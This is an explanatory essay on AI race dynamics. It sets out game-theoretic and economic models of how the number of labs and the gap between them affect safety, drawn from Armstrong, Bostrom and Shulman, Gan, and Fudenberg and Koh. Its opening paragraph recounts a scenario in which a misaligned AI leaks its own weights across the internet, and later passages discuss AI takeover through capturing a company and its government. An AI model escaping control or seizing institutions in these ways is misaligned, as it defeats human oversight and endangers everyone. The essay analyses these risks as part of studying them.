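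This is roughly what the close-second thesis predicts, but the rivals are only part of the explanation. The story also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*. The rivals also fail to contain Agent-4, which lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it before the shutdown. In November it leaks its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across the internet, where any government with enough computers can run it.

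### The argument for a decisive advantage

Bostrom supplied the theory behind such scenarios in *Superintelligence*. He treats the speed at which an AI improves as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, every improvement increases optimisation power, and if recalcitrance rises more slowly, progress accelerates. This is why Bostrom thought a decisive strategic advantage was likely in a fast takeoff and unlikely in a slow one.

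In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain the ability to dominate even in a slower takeoff. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". At several points in the last 300 years, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is equivalent to a 30-year lead then, and he thought leads of that length were fairly common. He put the chance that one project would gain the ability to dominate at 30 percent or more.

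The usual objection was that a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that the leader only needs more secret ideas than anyone else, because it can use everybody's published ideas too. He also expected about as many leaks per year as now, which would mean far fewer leaks per discovery when discoveries come ten times as fast.

His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws the main argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company's secret ideas would take its rivals a year to rediscover. If public discoveries make everyone ten times faster, the rivals need only about five weeks, so the company would have to accumulate ten times as many secrets to stay a year ahead. Kokotajlo still thought that one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30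 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

*AI 2027* avoids the mistake by having the acceleration come from OpenBrain's own AIs, which do most of its research. OpenBrain does not share the best of them, so its rivals speed up much less. Whether the first-mover thesis holds in reality depends heavily on this assumption. If published research and widely sold models account for most of the speed-up, followers will accelerate almost as soon as the leader does.

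### Gradual and widely shared progress

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, expects progress to be shared. He thinks most innovation consists of many small improvements by many firms that trade with and copy one another. A project that kept everything to itself would lose access to most of those improvements, so it would be unlikely to outgrow the whole economy from a small start.

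Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He expects that before anyone has an AI that is excellent at research, many developers will have AIs that are fairly good at it, and these will already have transformed the economy. His test for this kind of takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence instead comes first, arriving in December 2027, and the boom in robot factories begins only in 2028.

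According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano accepts that a major country could pull ahead technologically and easily win a war, and doubts only that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that a company doesn't need to fight its government if it can take control of that government through lobbying and persuasion, probably on behalf of a misaligned AI that already controls the company. In *AI 2027*, the government and the company become partners, so by the end the leader is a major country and Christiano's doubt about companies no longer applies.

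There are also physical reasons to doubt that superior AI would bring domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the fear that AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile shield. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures, and others who think espionage would make any advantage brief. Belief in the first-mover thesis can still be dangerous even if the thesis is false. The paper adds that fear of a first strike, even if mistaken, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

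According to a RAND paper that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter, acting alone may make sense for the United States if a decisive advantage is possible and the country can stay dominant. But if the technology spreads too easily, no single country can dictate terms to the rest.

### If every builder fails

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it matters little who is first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that any group that builds superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. In their view, developers can't choose or inspect the goals of the AIs they train, so those goals will differ unpredictably from the intended ones. A superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to preserve humanity, and developers could not learn from their first failure because it would kill everyone.

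On this view, a careful company with a long lead would still fail, only a little later than a careless one, and a close competitor would fail too. A lead helps only if the company uses it to stop, and Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban so that everyone stops together.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the slower ending of *AI 2027* about whether lessons from weak AIs apply to strong ones. In that ending, OpenBrain reads Safer-1's reasoning, tries many training methods, finds one that works, and then has each model help oversee a more capable successor. If this method carries over to superintelligence, it matters a great deal whether the first builder is willing to shut down its best model. Otherwise, the builder's character hardly matters. The scenario doesn't settle whether the method carries over, and in it OpenBrain would find out too late if the final model were misaligned.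 Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody has shown that alignment methods will work on a superintelligence, but nobody has shown that failure is nearly certain, which is a much stronger claim.

### How the forecasts have changed

Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year when they published, but their median estimates were later. A correction in July 2025 delayed the median by a year and a half. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that his median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

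The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months after the scenario's March date. China has not merged its AI companies as the scenario predicted, but the group still thinks China lags by about six months.

Its estimates of takeoff speed matter more for the question of who is first. The group's earlier model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI with each new method. Including that time makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. Lifland then shortens his own estimate of how long takeoff will last, because the model also leaves out AI that designs and manufactures chips.

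In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything over the course of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought from the start that this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the fast end, it would take about ten weeks, and a rival two months behind would have barely begun when the leader finished. At the slow end, it would take five years, and a two-month lead would be a thirtieth of that time.

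## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model: why a close rival can make the leader careless

In *AI 2027*, the main argument against pausing is that DeepCent is only two months behind. Twelve years before that scenario was published, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analysed this pressure using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The report became a journal article in 2016, and many later models of AI races build on it. It gives the clearest argument that a close rival makes the world less safe.

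### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability $c$, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and each chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

$$\text{score} = c - s$$

The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and the race ends. If that team chose safety level $s$, its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A safety level of 0.7 therefore means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

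A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and $1-e$ to each losing team, where $e$ is the losing team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

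Because capability and safety share a scale, the size of a gap in capability depends on how much precautions delay a team. If complete precautions would take a year, a three-month lead is a gap of 0.25. If they would take only three months, the same lead is a gap of 1, and the leader could take all of them and still draw level with a rival that took none.

### The leader's best safety level

Suppose that every team knows the capabilities of all the others, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of $\Delta$. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than $\Delta$ below the leader's. If the leader's level is $s$ and the second team undercuts it by just enough, the second team's payoff is about $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $(1-e)s$. It therefore prefers to undercut when

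$$s - \Delta > (1-e)s, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

So the leader's best choice is

$$s^* = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

If the leader is more careful than this, the second team overtakes it. Taking less care would add risk with no benefit to the leader.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a wide gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the gap narrows to 0.1 and the leader stays at 0.8, the second team can win by dropping its own safety just below 0.7. That gives it a payoff of almost 0.7, compared with 0.4 for letting the leader win. The leader responds by cutting its safety slightly, the second team cuts again, and so on until the leader reaches 0.2. There the second team gets 0.1 whether it undercuts or not, so it stops, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

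The same formula gives the chance of disaster for other gaps and levels of enmity:

| Gap | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

These percentages illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. The second team never wins when everyone knows each team's capabilities, but it still does harm because it would overtake a more careful leader.

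A third team has no effect on the leader as long as it stays third, because only the gap between the leader and the second team matters. So in this model, a funder who helps a distant follower does no harm until that follower becomes the runner-up or helps the existing runner-up get closer to the leader.

### Adding teams and sharing information

Armstrong and colleagues find the average danger by giving each team a random capability, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. When $\mu$ is close to 0, teams take no precautions.

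They then compare three cases. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With $n$ teams, each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount raises that chance in proportion to $1/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, so its cost is in proportion to $1/n$. The two balance when $s = \mu/(en)$, or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. In the second case each team knows only its own capability, and in the third everyone knows everything. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

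| What each team knows | Two teams, $\mu=2$ | Five teams, $\mu=2$ | Two teams, $\mu=4$ | Five teams, $\mu=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, adding teams always increases the danger. The average gap between the best two teams is $\mu/(n+1)$, so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. If teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, they all take full precautions when there are fewer than $\mu/e$ of them, and adding teams beyond that number increases the danger.

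The result can reverse when teams know only their own capability. Weak teams then take the most risk, and they are less likely to win when there are more competitors. Five teams are safer than two if $\mu$ is above about 3.8 at an enmity of 0.5, or above about 7.3 at an enmity of 1.

Information usually makes the race more dangerous too. Teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. Whether knowing everybody's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own depends on enmity and $\mu$. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer when $\mu$ is below about 1.7 and more dangerous above that. At the maximum enmity it is never safer. AI companies know their own capabilities and learn a lot about their rivals' from the models those rivals release, so they probably fall between the last two rows of the table.

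Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust among the remaining teams, and favouring research methods where teams gain little by being careless. Later economics papers, including *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), study the number of firms in more detail.

### When the better team can lose

In the original model, the tiniest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with a probability. For two states with scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

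$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[-m(k_1-k_2)]}$$

The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. If the first state is ahead by 0.1, it has a 52 percent chance of winning when $m$ is 1, 62 percent when $m$ is 5, and over 99 percent when $m$ is 50. As $m$ grows without limit, the race approaches the original one.

They find that, under most conditions, making a race more decisive either raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. In a less decisive race, luck matters more, so a state gains less by skimping on safety. They prove this result for states that know no one's capability and for states that know only their own. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than an extremely indecisive one. In their simulations of that case, the danger rises sharply at first, then falls slightly once $m$ passes about 20.

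Learning a rival's capability calms states that are far apart and alarms those that are close, and decisiveness ($m$) determines which effect is stronger. In one simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and $\mu$ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability when $m$ is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. So the original warning about information holds mainly for races in which a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

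Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give the Space Race as an example of information intensifying a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that its rival was close, gave priority to its own delayed satellite project, and put a satellite in orbit four months later. The missile race shows what can happen when states don't know who is ahead. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. But by 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union only four. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 without setting off a race.

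These cases are weak support for the model because they show that beliefs about a rival can make a state hurry, but give little evidence on whether it also took fewer precautions. The Manhattan Project is a better example, because some of its physicists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller privately urged a delay for more calculations. The team showed that the danger was improbable and went ahead with the test, though Teller and others remained worried. The team was hurrying partly because it feared a German bomb, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

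It is hard to say how decisive the race for transformative AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If developers reach transformative AI mainly by making today's models larger and training them longer, a small advantage could matter a great deal. If the race depends on an undiscovered method, luck would matter more, which would put less pressure on the leader.

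Secrecy looks worse when developers can respond to each other over time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can reward a rival for holding back. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any moment, and find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that warnings about danger can also speed up a race. A laboratory that reports a dangerous capability helps defenders prepare, but it also reveals its progress. More advanced laboratories therefore keep quiet more often. But if a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower chance of a shared accident, the warnings it chooses to give lower the expected risk even when they speed up a rival.

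### Letting the loser share the prize

If enmity makes leaders careless, one remedy is to make losing less painful. Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise to give a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the original model.

The winner gives away a share $\tau$ of its profits. The companies also have some enmity towards the donations, $d$, which is low if they like the causes and 1 if they think the donations are as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies the companies' enmity towards each other by

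$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

In the earlier example with a narrow gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level was 0.2. If $d$ is 0.2 and the winner gives away half its profits, effective enmity falls to about 0.28 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.36. If the winner gives away five sixths of them, effective enmity falls to 0.1 and the leader takes every precaution.

The leader also gains. Without the clause, its expected payoff is 0.2, because it wins but usually causes a disaster. With the stronger promise, it keeps a sixth of the profits and values the donations at 80 percent of what they would be worth if it kept them, so its payoff is about 0.83. The second team's payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.75. In general, Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous. If $d$ is at most 0.5, a leader that would not otherwise be completely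 safe can always find a clause worth joining.

This supports part of the argument for several developers, since a close second does much less harm if it expects to share in the leader's success. But the clause has to be credible, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The remedy also works best when companies are competing for money. A promise of donations would do little to reassure a government that fears domination by a rival, or a company whose staff think a competitor's values are dangerous.

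### What a defender of the close second would reject

One of the model's most doubtful assumptions is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Losing teams would probably have powerful systems too. To account for this, Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions, and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more safety depends on the loser. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and losers tend to be the weaker states, which often take fewer precautions. Dropping the assumption therefore weakens the case for a close second.

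It also matters which follower receives help. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidising the less safety-conscious developer is often better, because the careful one will compromise less on safety to compete. But in some versions of the model, it is safer to help a developer that is far more careful than the rest. A funder would need to know how the risks from different developers add up, and nobody has measured that.

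The assumption that a second team's safety research helps nobody else is easier to reject, because developers can copy one another's methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although there is little evidence of how well these work over the long term. Suppose the second team publishes a method that halves how much precautions slow every team down. A gap of 0.1 then works like a gap of 0.2, and at an enmity of 0.5 the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 percent. But the method would have to cut the slowdown to a quarter to match the safety of a 0.4 gap. The leader might also have found the method itself in the extra time a longer lead allows.

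A defender would also deny that the race ends with one winner. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI companies may instead compete indefinitely. The first company might gain little from being first, because later ones can learn from its research and mistakes. Enmity would then be low, and in the original model low enmity lets even a company with a narrow lead be careful. Customers could also punish an unsafe company by going elsewhere, which they couldn't do if one company had already won. But Askell and colleagues warn that endless races still give companies a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

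A wide gap can be dangerous if the race continues. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race in which followers can also use a risky technology, and a moderately hostile follower waits until it has caught up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the results, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. So the advice to keep rivals far apart does not hold for bitter enemies if the follower can still act.

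Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than total defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption in a model of two rival states, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A leader that fears catastrophe enough will pause even while its rival races, and how much fear this takes depends on the gap between them. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas imply that a state level with its rival will pause alone only if catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. With a gap of 0.2, the leader will pause if catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad. So a close rival still makes caution harder in this model, but not impossible.

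The most important objection is that the second team might be able to contain the leader's mistakes. In the original model, any failure by the winner is a disaster for everyone. Suppose instead that a close second can contain such a failure with probability $q$, while a distant one cannot. The chance of disaster is then $(1-s)(1-q)$. With an enmity of 0.5, narrowing the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the leader's failure rate from 20 to 80 percent, so the second team has to contain more than three quarters of failures to reduce the chance of disaster. If the gap narrows only to 0.3, it has to contain more than half. Either would be hard for a team whose AI may share the leader's flaws, and a leader that expects a rescue might take even less care.

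But the calculation assumes that the leader would use a longer lead to be careful. If the leader would be careless anyway, narrowing the gap does not make it less careful, so any chance of containing a failure is an improvement, provided the second team's system does not add more risk than it removes.

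## Economic models and an experiment of 2026: what changes when labs are added

In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, but each team chooses its safety level only once and the model does not represent time. In 2026 several economists studied the question again with models that measure delay in months, let rivals react to each other, or vary how much each developer has to spend. Two other researchers published an experiment in which people raced for a prize. These 2026 studies come closest to testing the advice to keep several well-resourced AI developers (often called "labs") at the frontier.

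### A shared danger and a private prize

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the most detailed of these models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* follows a group of labs through takeoff. Each lab splits its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research (the work that produces stronger AI models). Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent, so each lab chooses only how to split the rest between customers and capability research. A lab that devotes half its computing power to capability research gets through takeoff in 18 months.

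Running a powerful model adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds more. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces both dangers. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, $V$. It is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is

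$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If $V$ is 1 percent, a month's delay lowers the hazard by 0.01.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all of them. Otherwise every lab ends up with a business worth $B$, and one lab also wins commercial leadership, worth another $3B$. Each month that a lab finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival to leadership by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075, so each month improves the odds by about 8 percent. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together wins leadership 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

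Suppose that one of three labs considers a month's delay. It loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because it values later rewards less, and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize get worse. In return the world becomes safer, but only a third of the danger comes from this lab, so its delay lowers the hazard by $V/3$. It accepts the delay only if $V/3$ is at least 2.75 percent, which means that $V$ must be at least 8.25 percent. For any number of labs, the condition is

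$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, which here equals $3/(3+N)$. The right-hand side is the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear:

- With two labs, it is $2 \times 0.25 + 7.5 \times 1 \times 0.6$, or 5.0 percent a month.
- With three labs, it is $3 \times 0.25 + 7.5 \times 2 \times 0.5$, or 8.3 percent.
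- With four labs, it is $4 \times 0.25 + 7.5 \times 3 \times 0.43$, or 10.6 percent.

A common rule slows every lab at once, so it lowers the whole hazard without making any lab fall behind in the contest. A month of delay is then worthwhile if its benefit exceeds the discount rate of 0.25 percent. Racing labs need a larger benefit to justify delay, partly because they are competing for the prize and partly because of what Gan calls the hazard externality, which is that each lab ignores the danger its speed poses to its rivals' businesses.

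### From one lab to five

With a higher hurdle, labs stop slowing down sooner, so they put more computing power into capability research and finish takeoff earlier.

| Labs | Hurdle (a month) | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
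| Four racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five racing | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With a single lab, the formula gives a hurdle of 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule. A monopolist has nobody to beat and bears all the damage it causes, so it would be just as careful, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Adding a second lab raises that chance the most, by 47 percentage points. A third adds 22 points and a fourth only 6. A fifth changes nothing because four labs already put everything except their safety share into capability research. This pattern counts against the close-second thesis, which values the second lab most.

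The risk of catastrophe depends on how much a head start helps a lab, as well as on the number of labs. If a head start improved a lab's odds only half as much, the risk with three labs would be 49 percent, compared with 53 percent for two labs in the original contest. A head start might matter less in this way if customers could easily switch to a later, better model. If being early made no difference to the prize, three labs would take 55 months and the risk would fall to 12 percent.

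The hazard externality also causes a substantial part of the danger. When Gan removes it and leaves the contest in place, the risk falls to 33 percent. Removing either cause has a large effect because the two multiply each other. A lab that ignores most of the damage it does responds more strongly to any reward for speed. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule.

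The common rule in the table is also extremely strict. It would lengthen takeoff by more than four years and leave almost no computing power for capability research. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent, only slightly lower than with two racing labs.

### Which results depend on the inputs

The figures in the row for three labs are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's example scenario, assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, and sets $\kappa$ so that three labs devote that share. The model then produces the comparisons with other numbers of labs and with a common rule.

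Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe for three racing labs. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest accounts for less than half of that gap on average. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the calibration fails, because labs would put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the danger from AI are 5 to 10 percent. The surveys weren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the table isn't a reliable guide for someone who believes such figures.

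A stranger assumption in the main version is that adding a lab leaves the industry's total danger unchanged as long as every lab keeps the same speed. A fourth lab makes the other three less dangerous, since each now accounts for a quarter of the hazard instead of a third. Gan also tries a version in which every lab carries a fixed amount of danger. The formula for that version gives hurdles of 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. So adding labs beyond the third makes every lab slightly more careful, because each has less chance of winning the prize. Total risk still rises with each added lab up to five. Five labs go at the same speed as two but produce two and a half times the cumulative hazard.

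The direction of the result is therefore more robust than its size. Labs also race harder when takeoff is shorter. With $\kappa$ unchanged, three labs put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research if a full-speed takeoff lasts nine months, and 33 percent if it lasts three years.

### Restraint, audits and open publication

One lab can reduce the danger alone, but not by much. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, because each now has about an even chance of winning the prize and slightly less to gain from speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint by a single lab also achieves only part of what it would if all three adopted it. If one lab cuts its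 capability research to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

An 18-point drop would still be a remarkable achievement for one company, but a lab that slowed down to achieve it would almost certainly lose the prize. A voluntary promise to go slowly would therefore not last in this model, because at the common rule's pace every lab would gain by speeding up again.

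Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, and concludes that it will not slow the race because it doesn't limit speed. Its audits could still push labs to do more safety work. If every lab devoted 25 percent of its computing power to safety as a result, three racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would be 54 percent. The faster research would offset part of the benefit, but the risk would still fall slightly more than it does when one lab holds back. A common rule combined with the same safety effort would reduce the risk to 4 percent.

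In practice, labs would have to serve customers to pay for their chips, but the model leaves out that income. A lab that raised its safety spending might therefore have less room to speed up than Gan's figures imply.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would bring forward everyone's arrival at transformative AI and everyone's danger in the same proportion, so no lab would have a reason to go faster than the group as a whole wants. Labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it.

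In practice, labs would publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals outside the model would also read what they published. Still, the result shows that closeness alone does not cause the danger. Labs that share everything are as close as rivals can be, and they are careful because they can't gain by pulling ahead.

### Why more money can help or hurt

In Gan's model, each new lab has its own computing power, as it would if a funder created a new competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume that the industry's firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call doom. With more firms, a larger part of the pool goes to speed. The reason resembles the one in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model. A firm benefits from its safety work mainly if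 it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals.

So adding labs raises the danger whether each one brings new resources or takes them from the others. Together, the two models support limiting the number of labs more strongly than either does alone.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size below which a firm expects to gain from building artificial general intelligence. Above that size, competition makes the race so risky that building it has a negative expected value. Firms still race "because other firms are racing," explains Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, in a 2026 account by UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she teaches.

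A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that the winner gains 100 if all goes well, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. The winner's expected payoff is then $0.4 \times 100 - 0.6 \times 100$, or −20. If a rival wins, the firm gains nothing if all goes well and still loses 100 in a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −60. A firm that can't stop its rivals would therefore rather win than lose, even though it would prefer that nobody raced. This may be why some executives warn about AI while building it, and why they might sincerely want a rule that binds everyone.

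The effect of extra money also depends on the critical size, and this result most directly tests the "well-resourced" part of the close-second thesis. More resources for each firm always bring artificial general intelligence closer. When there are few firms, the extra money can also lower the risk of catastrophe on arrival, because firms spend part of it on safety, but when there are too many, it raises that risk. Dziuda therefore recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

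The goals of having several labs and having well-resourced labs therefore conflict. A funder who strengthens the second of two labs may make the systems safer when they arrive but leave governments less time to prepare. In a crowded field, the same grant could reduce both safety and the time to prepare. To use this result, the funder would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size, which depends on how much firms value winning and fear disaster. Nobody has measured that well. Executives' statements that they would prefer a slower race don't settle the question, because firms can want to slow down in either case.

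An extra competitor can make this race safer if it is careful. According to UChicago Harris, a publicly supported project that puts safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private firms to be more cautious. A firm that can credibly commit to going slowly can have a similar influence on its rivals. The commitment has to be believable, however. In Gan's model a lab would break such a promise, and in practice Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

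### Two firms that react to each other

In the models so far, each developer makes one choice for the whole race, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can keep adjusting their speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed, $g$, which is slower than a firm's full speed of 1. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research.

A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Compare the hazard of racing with two thresholds:

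- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the danger is smaller than what both firms gain by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety research. They race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, the danger is larger than even the private gain from racing. Permanent racing breaks down, because a leader does better by easing off for a while even if its rival never does.

Between the thresholds, either racing or mutual restraint can sustain itself. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9, between thresholds of 0.5 and 1. A leader with a small lead that slows to the pace of safety research while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced. This loss is enough to keep both firms racing, although both would be better off if both slowed down. The distance between the thresholds is $(1-g)\beta$, so the more a rival's progress hurts,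 the more easily firms get stuck in a race that neither wants.

In this model, a close second plays a helpful role that it doesn't have in Gan's. When restraint succeeds, the leader waits at the limit set by safety research while the follower races to catch up, and then they advance together. The follower's catching up helps calm the race here, whereas in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model it is the most dangerous moment. The difference arises because developers here can respond to each other's behavior. A leader can reasonably wait if it expects its rival to stop racing after catching up and can see whether the rival does.

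Secrecy weakens this restraint, because a firm that hides its progress for $L$ months can gain a lead of $L(1-g)$ months before anyone reacts. With six months of secrecy and safety research at half speed, the lead is three months. For some levels of danger, longer secrecy makes restraint impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the firms to track unreleased models.

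A different model by the same economists is less encouraging. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from these remarks and study two firms that can each stop once, permanently. In any equilibrium, the more advanced firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would before stopping. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both can still stop at a definite point. But if that information arrives slowly enough, or if each firm sufficiently doubts that its rival is rational, they may continue until disaster is certain.

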